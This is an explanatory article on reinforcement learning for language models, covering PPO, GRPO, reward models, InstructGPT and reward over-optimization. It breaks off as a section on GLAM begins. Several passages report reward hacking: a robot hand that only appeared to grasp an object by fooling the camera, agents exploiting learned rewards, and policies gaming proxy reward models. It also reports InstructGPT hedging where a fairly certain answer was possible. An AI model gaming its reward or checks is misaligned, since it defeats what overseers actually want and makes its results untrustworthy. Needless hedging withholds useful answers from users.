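# Training language models on environment reward instead of learned human preferences

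## How a reward trains a language model, and where the reward comes from

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Developers first train it to predict the next token across a very large body of text. It can then continue a document but has had no practice at carrying out tasks. In reinforcement learning, one of the later stages of training, the model attempts a task, the attempt receives a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make attempts with higher rewards more probable.

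The reward is a number that can come from learned human preferences or from an environment. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that became widely known through ChatGPT, people compare the model's outputs and pick the better one. Their choices form a preference dataset. A second network, the reward model, learns from this dataset to score new outputs, and the language model then trains on those scores. In other training runs, the model acts in an environment, a system that receives its actions, changes state and returns observations. The environment might be a text game, a simulated household or a computer with software to repair. These runs use no preference dataset, because the reward depends on what happened in the environment, such as whether the model won the game or the tests passed. Most of the mathematics is the same in both cases, and much of it is older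 than language models.

### States, actions and episodes

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) introduces the vocabulary with a thermostat. The state is the room's temperature, such as 65°F. The two possible actions are turning the heater on and turning it off. The reward is 1 whenever the temperature is within 2 degrees of 70°F, and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule that gives each action a probability in each state, and a sensible policy turns the heater on below 70°F. The environment determines how fast the room warms or cools, and the thermostat can influence the environment only through its actions. An episode, or rollout, is one complete attempt from the first observation to the final reward.

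Training aims to maximize the return, the sum of rewards from step $t$ onwards:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. RLHF normally sets it to 1. Many tasks give a single outcome reward at the end of the episode and none before, so with $\gamma = 1$ the return from every step equals that reward. If a model wins a game in forty moves, all forty get the same credit, including any mistakes.

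This arrangement is called a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, a reward function and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Often the agent sees only part of the state, which makes the process partially observable. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an example from TextWorld, a platform for text adventure games, in which the agent issues the command "go south" and reads that it is in front of a garden. The state also includes what the agent can't see, such as the contents of the other rooms, so the policy has to choose actions based on the history of what the agent has read and done.

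### A token or a command as the action

There are two common ways to fit a language model into this scheme. RLHF treats each token as an action and the text so far as the state. The next state is then the old text with the new token appended, as *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning* (Carta, Romac and colleagues, 2023) points out. Because nothing outside the model reacts between tokens, one can also treat the whole response as a single action. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes preference-based training this way, as a one-step decision process in which the model receives a prompt, gives a response and gets a score.

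Carta and colleagues set up their own method, GLAM, differently. The action is a complete command such as "turn left", and the environment determines what the model reads next. The model doesn't know the transition rule and has to learn its effects by acting. A command is still made of tokens, though, so its probability is a product of token probabilities. In the notation of *AgentRL* (2025), for a command $a_t$ with tokens $y_{t,1}, y_{t,2}, \dots$,

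$$\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) = \prod_{k} P_\theta(y_{t,k} \mid s_t, y_{t,<k})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. The state here has two parts, the condition of the environment and the text that has accumulated in the model's context, and the model conditions only on the text.

Recent agents also write out reasoning before they act. In the format that *SAPO* (2026) uses for household tasks, each response contains reasoning followed by a command. Only the command goes to the environment, but training also adjusts the probabilities of the reasoning tokens. The model did not write the text that the environment sends back, so *CriticSearch* (2025), which trains a model to use a search engine, masks the search results out of the gradient. The update is then based only on the model's own reasoning, queries and answers.

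The two schemes differ less in implementation than in their formal descriptions. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) train agents that work at a computer terminal for up to 64 turns, and they still define each generated token as an action. Such an agent differs from a chat model in RLHF in that something other than the model determines the text it receives between commands.

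### The policy gradient

Write $\tau$ for an episode and $R(\tau)$ for its total reward. Training should raise the average reward $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[R(\tau)]$. The difficulty is that the reward may come out of a game engine or a test suite, and neither has a derivative with respect to the model's weights. The policy gradient avoids the problem by differentiating the probability of the episode instead:

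$$p_\theta(\tau) = p(s_0) \prod_{t} \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

The identity $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$ turns the gradient of the average reward into an average of $R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau)$, which one can estimate by running episodes. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and only the policy's terms in that sum contain $\theta$. The starting state and the transition rule drop out. An action also can't affect rewards that came before it, so each action needs only the return that follows:

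$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t G_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

Moving the weights along the gradient of $\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ makes the action more probable, and the return sets how far to move them. So the training algorithm doesn't need a formula for the environment or a derivative of the reward. Any procedure that produces a number can supply the reward, so developers can replace a reward model with a test suite without changing the rest of the algorithm.

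In this raw form the estimate is very noisy. If every attempt at an easy task earns 1, the update pushes up the probability of all of them, good and mediocre alike. The remedy is to subtract a baseline, the reward one would have expected from that state anyway. A baseline that depends only on the state leaves the average gradient unchanged, because the probabilities of all actions sum to 1 and the gradient of a constant is zero. With the expected return $V(s_t)$ as the baseline, the multiplier becomes the advantage:

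$$A(s_t, a_t) = Q(s_t, a_t) - V(s_t)$$

$Q(s_t, a_t)$ is the expected return after taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. Training makes an action more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative.

### The critic and PPO

Actor-critic methods train a network to estimate $V$, which is not known exactly. This network is the critic, and the policy is the actor. The critic $V_\phi$ is trained by regression to minimize the squared difference between its prediction and a target, such as the return that followed. In the simplest version, the advantage is $G_t - V_\phi(s_t)$. If the critic predicted 0.6 and the return is 1, the advantage is +0.4; if the return is 0, the advantage is −0.6.

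Most implementations use a more flexible estimate, generalized advantage estimation, which adds up the critic's step-by-step surprises:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_\phi(s_{t+1}) - V_\phi(s_t)$$

At $\lambda = 1$ this equals the return minus the critic's prediction. Smaller values give more weight to the critic's later predictions and less to the return, which reduces noise but lets the critic's errors bias the gradient.

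Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the actor-critic method that RLHF made standard for language models. Collecting episodes is expensive, so one would like to take several gradient steps on each batch. But after the first step the policy is no longer the one that produced the data, and further steps can carry it far off. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, track the drift with a ratio and cap the benefit of increasing it:

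$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

$$J_{\text{PPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\Big]$$

Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that collected the batch, and $\epsilon$ is typically 0.2. With that value, if the old policy gave an action a probability of 0.10, the objective stops rewarding increases beyond 0.12 when the advantage is positive and decreases below 0.08 when it is negative. Because of the minimum, this limit applies only in the direction the advantage favors. If an update has moved the probability the wrong way, the full gradient remains and can bring it back.

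Schulman and colleagues tested the clip on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best run gets 1. Without a limit on the update, the average score was −0.39, worse than random, largely because of a collapse on one task. With the clip at $\epsilon = 0.2$, the average was 0.82. The best alternative, a penalty on the size of the policy change, reached 0.74. The experiment shows why some limit is necessary, but the policies were small networks with two layers of 64 units, so we can't tell from these results which limit suits a language model.

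### GRPO: comparing attempts at the same task

The critic in PPO is usually another network about as large as the policy, with the memory and computing costs to match. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a work from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops the critic. The policy makes $G$ attempts at the same task, and the average reward of the group serves as the baseline. In the simplest form the advantage of attempt $i$ is

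$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

If a model tries four times to repair a bug and the tests pass on one attempt, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0 and their mean is 0.25. Subtracting the mean gives the successful attempt an advantage of +0.75 and each failure −0.25. All tokens in an attempt share its advantage, so the update makes every token of the success more probable and every token of the failures less probable. A mistaken step in the successful attempt is reinforced as much as the line that fixed the bug, whereas a critic can in principle give the two different advantages.

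The original version in *DeepSeekMath* also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For the four attempts above, this is about 0.43, so the advantages become roughly +1.73 and −0.58. The division gives extra weight to lopsided groups. After division, a single success in sixteen attempts has an advantage of about 3.9, while each success in a group with eight successes out of sixteen has an advantage of 1. Some later variants leave the division out for this reason. Lambert notes that leaving it out gives less weight to a single success on a hard problem, which may be the most useful attempt in the batch.

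If all four attempts fail or all four succeed, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the group about how to do the task. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) therefore collects only attempts with a nonzero advantage until there are enough for an update. With a critic, four failures can still produce a gradient. If the critic had predicted 0.3, each failure has an advantage of −0.3 at the start. But this gradient only makes the failed attempts less likely, and it fades as the critic's predictions approach zero. Neither method can learn from a success that never occurs. Whether a critic is worth the extra computing resources depends on batch size and the kind of task, among other things.

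### The penalty for drifting from a reference model

A language model is already highly skilled when reinforcement learning begins, and updates that increase reward can damage those skills. Many training runs therefore keep a fixed copy of the starting model, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and penalize the policy for moving away from it. This penalty limits how much the policy changes over the whole run, whereas PPO's clip limits the change in each step relative to a different model, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, which is replaced with every new batch.

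The usual measure of that distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(\pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{ref}})$ over text that the policy produces. RLHF with PPO subtracts the penalty from the reward at each token:

$$r_t' = r_t - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

With $\beta = 0.04$, a token that is twice as probable under the policy as under the reference model costs about 0.03 of reward. GRPO leaves the rewards alone and puts the penalty directly into the objective. Write $n_i$ for the number of tokens in attempt $i$, $C_{i,t}$ for the clipped minimum from the PPO objective at token $t$ (with $A_i$ as the advantage), and $D_{i,t}$ for the estimated KL divergence at that token. The whole expression is then

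$$J_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{t}\big(C_{i,t} - \beta\, D_{i,t}\big)\Big]$$

*DeepSeekMath* set $\beta$ to 0.04 and sampled 64 attempts per question. It took only one gradient step per batch, so the ratio was still 1 and the clip had no effect.

In RLHF, the KL penalty also keeps the policy close to the kind of text the reward model can score reliably. A reward model is reliable only for text similar to its training data, and a policy that strays far enough will find bad outputs that score well. A program that compares an answer with the known solution doesn't have this weakness. According to Lambert, KL penalties have become less common as developers have moved to this kind of reward, and many have switched them off entirely.

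### A critic is not a reward model

The reward model and the critic are easy to confuse because both are often language models with an extra output that produces a single number. PPO-based RLHF keeps both in memory, along with the policy and the reference model. The reward model defines what counts as a good output. It learns from human comparisons to give the preferred output in each pair a higher score, and it normally stays fixed while the policy trains. The critic predicts how much reward is still to come in an episode. It learns from the policy's own episodes, so its targets shift as the policy changes.

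GRPO replaces the critic with a group average without changing the goal of training. Removing the reward model without a substitute would leave nothing to maximize. A poor critic makes learning noisier or skews individual updates, whereas a poor reward model causes even a competent optimizer to maximize the wrong thing.

A critic can predict any reward. GLAM trains with PPO, and its critic, a small network on top of the language model, predicts the score from a grid world, which involves no human preferences. Using GRPO doesn't show where the reward comes from either. It is now the method most associated with automatic checking, but *DeepSeekMath* ran it on scores from a learned network. In the paper's comparison of different reward functions, the labels for training that network came from a rule that checked answers.

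### Four sources of reward

| Source | What computes the number | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | A network that scores the output | Comparisons between outputs |
| Simulator's built-in score | The rules of the game or simulation | The rules, the goal and the points |
| Checking program | Code that matches the answer against a known one, runs tests or inspects the final state | The tasks, the answers and the tests |
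| Model as judge | A language model that reads the attempt and grading instructions | The instructions, and any human feedback used to train the judge |

The simulator and the checking program supply environment reward in the plain sense. Training on checked answers is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) gives mathematics and code as typical domains for this method, because it is possible to check whether a final answer matches the correct one or a program passes its tests.

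A language model judge is harder to classify because its role depends on the question. If the question is narrow and factual, such as whether a file now contains a customer's new address, the judge does much the same job as a checking program and may handle odd formatting better. If the question is which of two replies is more helpful, the judge replaces a reward model, and Lambert reports that judges tend to do worse than dedicated reward models on tests of that skill. If the judge was itself trained with RLHF, its judgments also depend indirectly on a preference dataset.

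Zhang and colleagues instead distinguish one-step training from training over many steps in an environment. Their one-step category, which they call "preference-based", includes single answers that a rule marks right or wrong. This grouping is useful for studying planning and tool use, but it is misleading about human data, because training on a mathematics problem with an automatic check uses no preference dataset even though the episode is one step long. Whether the environment responds between actions is independent of what computes the reward, and a training run can combine the two in any way.

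Training without a preference dataset still involves human choices. Somebody chose the thermostat's target of 70°F and its tolerance of 2 degrees. The designers of a simulator choose which commands exist and what earns a point. In their control experiments, Wei and colleagues took tasks that give a small reward at every step, rescaled the average to lie between 0 and 1, and gave it only at the end, which made the same task a different learning problem. Checks can also encode matters of taste. The French company Mistral rewarded its reasoning model Magistral for correct answers and also for reasoning in the user's language, which somebody at the company preferred. RLHF gathers human judgements of individual outputs after they exist, while an environment reward fixes the judgement in advance as a rule that applies to every attempt, including attempts its writer never imagined.

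### Two meanings of "align"

The word "alignment" has two meanings in this literature. In RLHF, an aligned model does what its users and developers want. Carta and colleagues use the word for the fit between a model's knowledge and an environment, which they also call functional grounding. A model aligned in this sense issues commands that are valid in its environment and have the effects it predicts. For example, it doesn't try to pick up a key that isn't in the room. Carta and colleagues explicitly allow the environment to be a simulated world whose physics differs from ours.

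Either kind of alignment can occur without the other. A courteous and honest assistant may be very bad at operating a web shop, and an agent that operates the shop flawlessly may buy things its user never wanted. Environment reward directly trains alignment with the environment. It trains alignment with people only as far as the task and the check express what they want. For example, a thermostat can hold a room at 70°F all winter while everyone in it would have preferred 66°F.

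## Reward models learned from human comparisons: the 2017 experiments and InstructGPT

RLHF grew out of experiments in environments that already had a reward. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents on Atari games and simulated robots but hid the score from them. Instead, people compared short video clips of the agents' behavior, and the researchers used the hidden score only to check how well the agents had learned.

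The method was meant for tasks that have no built-in score. To train a robot to scramble an egg, for example, someone would have to write a reward function based on the robot's sensor readings. A simple approximation of that function often rewards behavior that nobody wanted. But a person who can't write the function can usually still tell which of two attempts is better.

The policy and the reward model trained at the same time. The reward model learned from human comparisons of clips lasting one to two seconds. For each pair, a person picked the better clip, declared a tie, or marked the two as impossible to compare, typically in three to five seconds. New clips kept coming from the current policy, so the comparisons covered behavior it had recently picked up.

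### The Bradley–Terry loss

A comparison gives no number for either clip, so training needs an assumption that connects rewards with choices. Let $R_1$ and $R_2$ be the predicted rewards of two clips, each summed over the steps of the clip. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, assumes that the odds of a person choosing clip 1 over clip 2 are $e^{R_1}$ to $e^{R_2}$. The probability of choosing clip 1 is then

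$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_1 - R_2)}} = \sigma(R_1 - R_2)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Elo ratings in chess work in much the same way, with the difference between two players' ratings giving the chance that one beats the other.

The reward model should make the choices that people actually made as probable as possible. If the choices are independent, their joint probability is a product, and maximizing a product is the same as minimizing the sum of the negative logarithms:

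$$L = -\sum \log \sigma(R_w - R_l)$$

The sum runs over all comparisons, $w$ marks the clip the person chose, and $l$ marks the other one. A tie counts as half a choice for each clip.

Suppose the model scores clip 1 at 1.2 and clip 2 at 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability that the person chooses clip 1 is 0.69. If they choose clip 1, the loss is $-\log 0.69 = 0.37$. If they choose clip 2, it is $-\log 0.31 = 1.17$. The slope of the loss with respect to the difference is −0.31 after a choice of clip 1 and +0.69 after a choice of clip 2. Training therefore widens the gap between the scores if the person chooses clip 1 and narrows it if they choose clip 2, with a gradient more than twice as large in the second case.

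The model can learn a reward for each step even though nobody marks which moment of a clip was good, because similar moments recur in many clips, some chosen and some not. It can't learn an absolute level, because adding 5 to the score of every clip leaves the differences between scores, and therefore the loss, unchanged. The researchers therefore rescaled the predictions before using them as rewards.

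People also make mistakes, even on easy pairs, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that an answer is random. This assumption limits the loss from one comparison to about 3. Otherwise, a wrong click on a pair whose scores differ by 10 would produce a loss of 10.

### Atari and robots without the score

To hide the reward from the agent, the researchers covered the score display in the Atari games with a black rectangle. They also stopped episodes from ending when a robot fell over, since the agent could have learned from the ending alone that falling is bad. Their second source of labels was a program that read the true reward and always chose the clip with more of it.

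| Task | Source of comparisons | Result against training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | People, 700 | Nearly as good on all eight |
| Eight simulated robot tasks | Program, 1,400 | Slightly better |
| BeamRider, Pong | Program, 3,300 | As good or close |
| Seaquest, Qbert | Program | Close in the end, but slower |
| Space Invaders, Breakout | Program | Worse throughout, with substantial learning |
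| Qbert | People, 5,500 | Failed to clear the first level |
| Enduro | People, 5,500 | Better than the same kind of algorithm with the true score |

On most Atari games, human comparisons worked about as well as the program's comparisons or slightly worse. Each result with human labels comes from a single run, while the other results are averages of three to five runs, so small differences in the table don't mean much.

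In the racing game Enduro, an agent trained on a reward learned from human comparisons did better than an A3C agent trained on the game's own score. The game awards points for passing other cars, which an agent rarely manages by driving randomly. People tended to prefer clips that showed any progress toward passing a car, so the learned reward gave the agent something to improve on long before its first successful pass. Adding intermediate rewards of this kind is called reward shaping. However, an older algorithm, DQN, trained on the game's score, did about as well as the agent trained on human comparisons.

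On Ant, a four-legged robot, the instructions told people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. The built-in reward also had a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus was less useful. Human insight can't explain the results with 1,400 automatic comparisons, since the program that made them knew only the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward is denser because the reward model gives positive scores to any behavior that usually comes before a high reward. A learned reward can therefore help when a long episode has only one reward, at the end, even if the environment's reward is correct.

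The researchers also taught behaviors that had no score. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), they also spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip, which produced a less elegant flip.

In the 2017 experiments, when the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, some Pong agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played endless volleys. The reward model had captured only part of the game, and the researchers collected no more comparisons that could correct it. In another task, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object moved between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Here the comparisons were wrong, and more of them from the same camera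 angle would have reinforced this behavior. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) added expert demonstrations and trained agents on nine games. The agents beat an imitation-learning baseline on seven, but there were again cases of reward hacking, where the agent raises the learned reward without playing well.

### InstructGPT

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied the method to language models with up to 6.7 billion parameters. They collected about 65,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts and gave each finished summary a single reward. People preferred their 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to those by the people who wrote the posts 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate such summaries, the figure was 43%.

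InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, extended this method from summaries to almost any kind of instruction. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, started from GPT-3, which could continue a text but often did not do what the user wanted. They hired about 40 contractors to supply the human data.

The contractors first wrote demonstration replies to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 was trained to imitate these replies. The contractors also wrote most of the prompts, because few users of the original GPT-3 submitted instructions.

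For the next step, contractors ranked between four and nine of the models' replies to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of $K$ replies contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so ranking nine replies gives 36 comparisons. A reward model with 6 billion parameters then trained on these pairs. For a prompt $x$, its loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{(w,l)} \log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

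This is the Bradley–Terry loss again, but with one score $r$ for a whole reply instead of a sum over the steps of a clip. Pairs from the same ranking share many replies. When the researchers shuffled the pairs as separate examples, the reward model overfit in a single pass, so they processed all pairs from a prompt as one example.

A reward model trained this way predicted the choices of contractors outside its training group 69.6% of the time. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. The model thus did nearly as well as a second contractor would have, but the contractors often disagreed.

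In the last step, PPO trained the imitation model to get high scores from the reward model on about 31,000 customer prompts, over 256,000 episodes. The critic started as a copy of the reward model. The KL penalty had a weight of 0.02 and used the imitation model from before PPO as its reference.

Ouyang and colleagues call their environment a bandit, meaning a problem with a single decision and no later consequences. It presents a random customer prompt, receives one reply, returns the reward model's score and ends the episode. Even if each token is treated as a step, the transitions are known in advance. Sun and van der Schaar point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) that the reward is the missing part and has to come from data. An Atari game responds to a bad move even if nobody evaluates it, but in InstructGPT's environment only the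 reward model responds to a reply, so a false claim has no consequence unless it lowers the score.

The full training objective was

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\Big] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log \pi_\theta(z)\big]$$

where $z$ is ordinary text from GPT-3's original training data. The $\gamma$ here is not a discount factor. It sets the weight on predicting that ordinary text, and its value was 27.8. The researchers added the extra term because PPO alone had made the model worse at some reading-comprehension and translation benchmarks. The term repaired most of this damage, and did so better than a stronger KL penalty.

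Contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT's replies to those of GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. They even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full-size GPT-3. On tasks where replies should use only the text provided, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of its replies and GPT-3 in 41%. InstructGPT did no better than GPT-3 on tests of social bias. The reinforcement learning took less than 2% as much computing as GPT-3's original training.

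The contractors who judged these models came from the team that supplied the training data, which could have inflated the results. A separate group that had produced none of the data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. Both groups were small, and the contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia. Usually only one contractor labeled each comparison.

The contractors' instructions also affected the model. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that there were too many factors to predict the result accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the model hedged partly because they had told the contractors to reward humility about what one knows. The reward model may then have given high scores to expressions of doubt even when the answer was fairly certain.

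### Over-optimization

When a policy trains against a reward model, quality at first rises with the score, but later it levels off and then falls while the score keeps rising. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, analyze this problem, called over-optimization, as a mismatch between the replies the reward model learned from and the replies it later scores.

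Measuring the effect with people would take a very large number of judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a model instead in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They took InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model and defined its scores as the true quality, or "gold" reward. This gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of replies. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on those labels, then optimized against the proxies while tracking the gold reward.

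They optimized in two ways, with PPO and with best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ replies and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting policy. The gold reward, measured from its starting value, followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

with separate constants $a$ and $b$ for each method. Close to the start, the term with $a$ dominates and optimization helps. The term with $b$ eventually wins. Setting the derivative to zero puts the best-of-$n$ peak at $d = a/2b$. At twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence, the formula gives no gain over the starting model at all. The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula from data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it went on to predict the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

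Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, so they tolerated more optimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training than a smaller one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The KL penalty made training settle earlier but did not change the gold reward at any given divergence, so it had the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

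Random error in the proxy would explain why the gold reward rises less than the proxy score, but not why it falls. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and the gold reward and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Then each extra point of proxy score brings half a point of gold reward on average, and more optimization still helps. For the gold reward to fall, this relation has to stop holding outside the training data. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the proxy learns to favor length, and the policy keeps lengthening its answers after the extra text stops being useful.

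New comparisons can fix some of this, as the Pong experiments suggested. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add $b\,d \log k$ to the final gold reward. They assume that the constants stay the same from round to round, and they didn't test the result.

Removing the separate reward model doesn't solve the problem. Direct preference methods train the policy on the comparisons themselves, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits the results of these methods, with GPT-4 as the judge. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports the same pattern across training methods and model sizes, sometimes before the first pass through the training data is complete. *Scaling Laws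 for Generative Reward Models* (2026) examines a newer design, in which the reward model writes a verdict with reasons instead of giving only a score. DeepSeek avoided neural reward models when it trained DeepSeek-R1 to reason.

### How far more comparisons go

Gao and colleagues saw that more comparisons helped but found no simple formula for how much. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, September 2026) gives one. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$.

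Their theory describes a simple selection problem. There is a large stock of possible replies, and the quality of each is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A prompt makes each reply relevant with probability $p$. The starting policy picks among the relevant replies without any information about quality. The trained policy has seen $M$ comparisons, chosen in advance, and may differ from the starting policy by an average KL divergence of at most $K$. Let $\Delta$ be the expected gain in quality. Then every such policy satisfies

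$$\Delta \le \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

In the other direction, as long as $p\sqrt{2M} \ge 4$, there is a set of at most $M$ comparisons and a proxy for which optimization achieves at least

$$\Delta \ge c\,\sigma \sqrt{\min\{K,\ \log(p\sqrt{2M})\}}$$

for some constant $c > 0$. Both results also hold when the labels are noisy and follow the Bradley–Terry model, except that $c$ then depends on the amount of noise.

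Best-of-$n$ sampling gives the intuition for how $K$ limits the gain. The best of $n$ normal draws lies about $\sigma\sqrt{2 \log n}$ above the average, and always picking it produces a KL divergence of about $\log n$. A KL divergence of $K$ therefore allows a gain of about $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The proof shows that no other method does better at the same divergence. For any $t > 0$, a standard inequality for KL divergence gives $\Delta \le K/t + t\sigma^2/2$, and minimizing the right-hand side over $t$ gives exactly $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

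$M$ sets a limit because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different replies, of which $2pM$ on average are relevant to the prompt. The comparisons contain no information about any other reply, so choosing one of those is no better than average. At most, a policy can find the best of about $2pM$ draws, which is better than average by about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(2pM)}$.

The proof that comparisons can achieve a gain of this order uses about $\sqrt{2M}$ replies and compares every pair once. This gives a full ranking, from which the policy picks the best relevant reply. Since $\log\sqrt{M}$ is half of $\log M$, the guaranteed gain is within a factor of about $\sqrt{2}$ of the upper limit when $M$ and $K$ are large.

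The KL budget should therefore grow with $\log(pM)$. A smaller budget wastes some of the information in the comparisons. With a larger one, the policy has nothing more to learn from them. The gain then levels off with the ideal proxy in the proof, but a proxy with systematic errors can produce the fall that Gao and colleagues measured.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold judge and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. They sampled 8,192 replies to each of 128 new prompts, used each proxy to select among them, and recorded the highest average gold reward achieved with any amount of selection.

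For the smallest proxy with noise-free labels, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation across ten dataset sizes. Curves proportional to $\sqrt{M}$ and $M$ explained only 80.3% and 57.1%, which clearly rules out growth that fast. The evidence for $\sqrt{\log M}$ over $\log M$ is weaker. For the same proxy, $\log M$ explained 99.0% with noise-free labels and fitted slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$ with noisy ones. With the larger proxies and noise-free labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted significantly better than $\log M$.

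If a developer goes from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000, the logarithm of $M$ rises from 10.3 to 12.6 and its square root from 3.21 to 3.55, so the achievable gain rises by about 11%. Going from 3,000 to 30,000 would have raised it by about 13%. These figures take $p = 1$ and leave out the constant term in the fitted curves. Doubling the gain would require quadrupling $\log M$, for example by going from a thousand comparisons to a trillion. Ten times as much data also raises the useful KL budget by $\log 10$, or about 2.3, which is enough to choose the best of roughly ten times as many replies. If the KL budget is fixed and is already the tighter limit, the extra comparisons don't increase the gain.

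In both studies, the "gold" judge is itself a language model trained to score replies. If it overrates long or confident answers, a policy that learns to write them counts as an improvement. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments leave out this gap between what the judge scores highly and what people want. The robot hand that fooled its evaluators is an example of this gap. Aouad and colleagues selected among replies from a fixed model instead of training a policy, so their curve may not apply exactly to PPO.

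Human judgments provide evidence that the fall itself is real. When Stiennon and colleagues kept optimizing against one reward model and asked people to judge the summaries, the model's scores eventually became negatively correlated with people's preferences.

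## GLAM: Flan-T5 trained on the reward of a text grid world

In February 2023, less than a year after InstructGPT, Carta and colleagues used PPO to train a language model without any preference dataset. They had Flan-T5, an open Google model with 780 million parameters, act in a simulated room described to it only in text, and the simulation supplied the reward. They call this the first study of functional grounding of language models through online reinforcement learning. "Online" means that the model keeps learning from its own new episodes instead of from a fixed set of recorded ones.

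A model trained on text may know that keys open doors but be unable to open a door itself. Carta and colleagues asked how fast a model learns once it can act, whether what it learns carries over to new objects and tasks, and whether it learns more by acting than by copying an expert.

### BabyAI-Text

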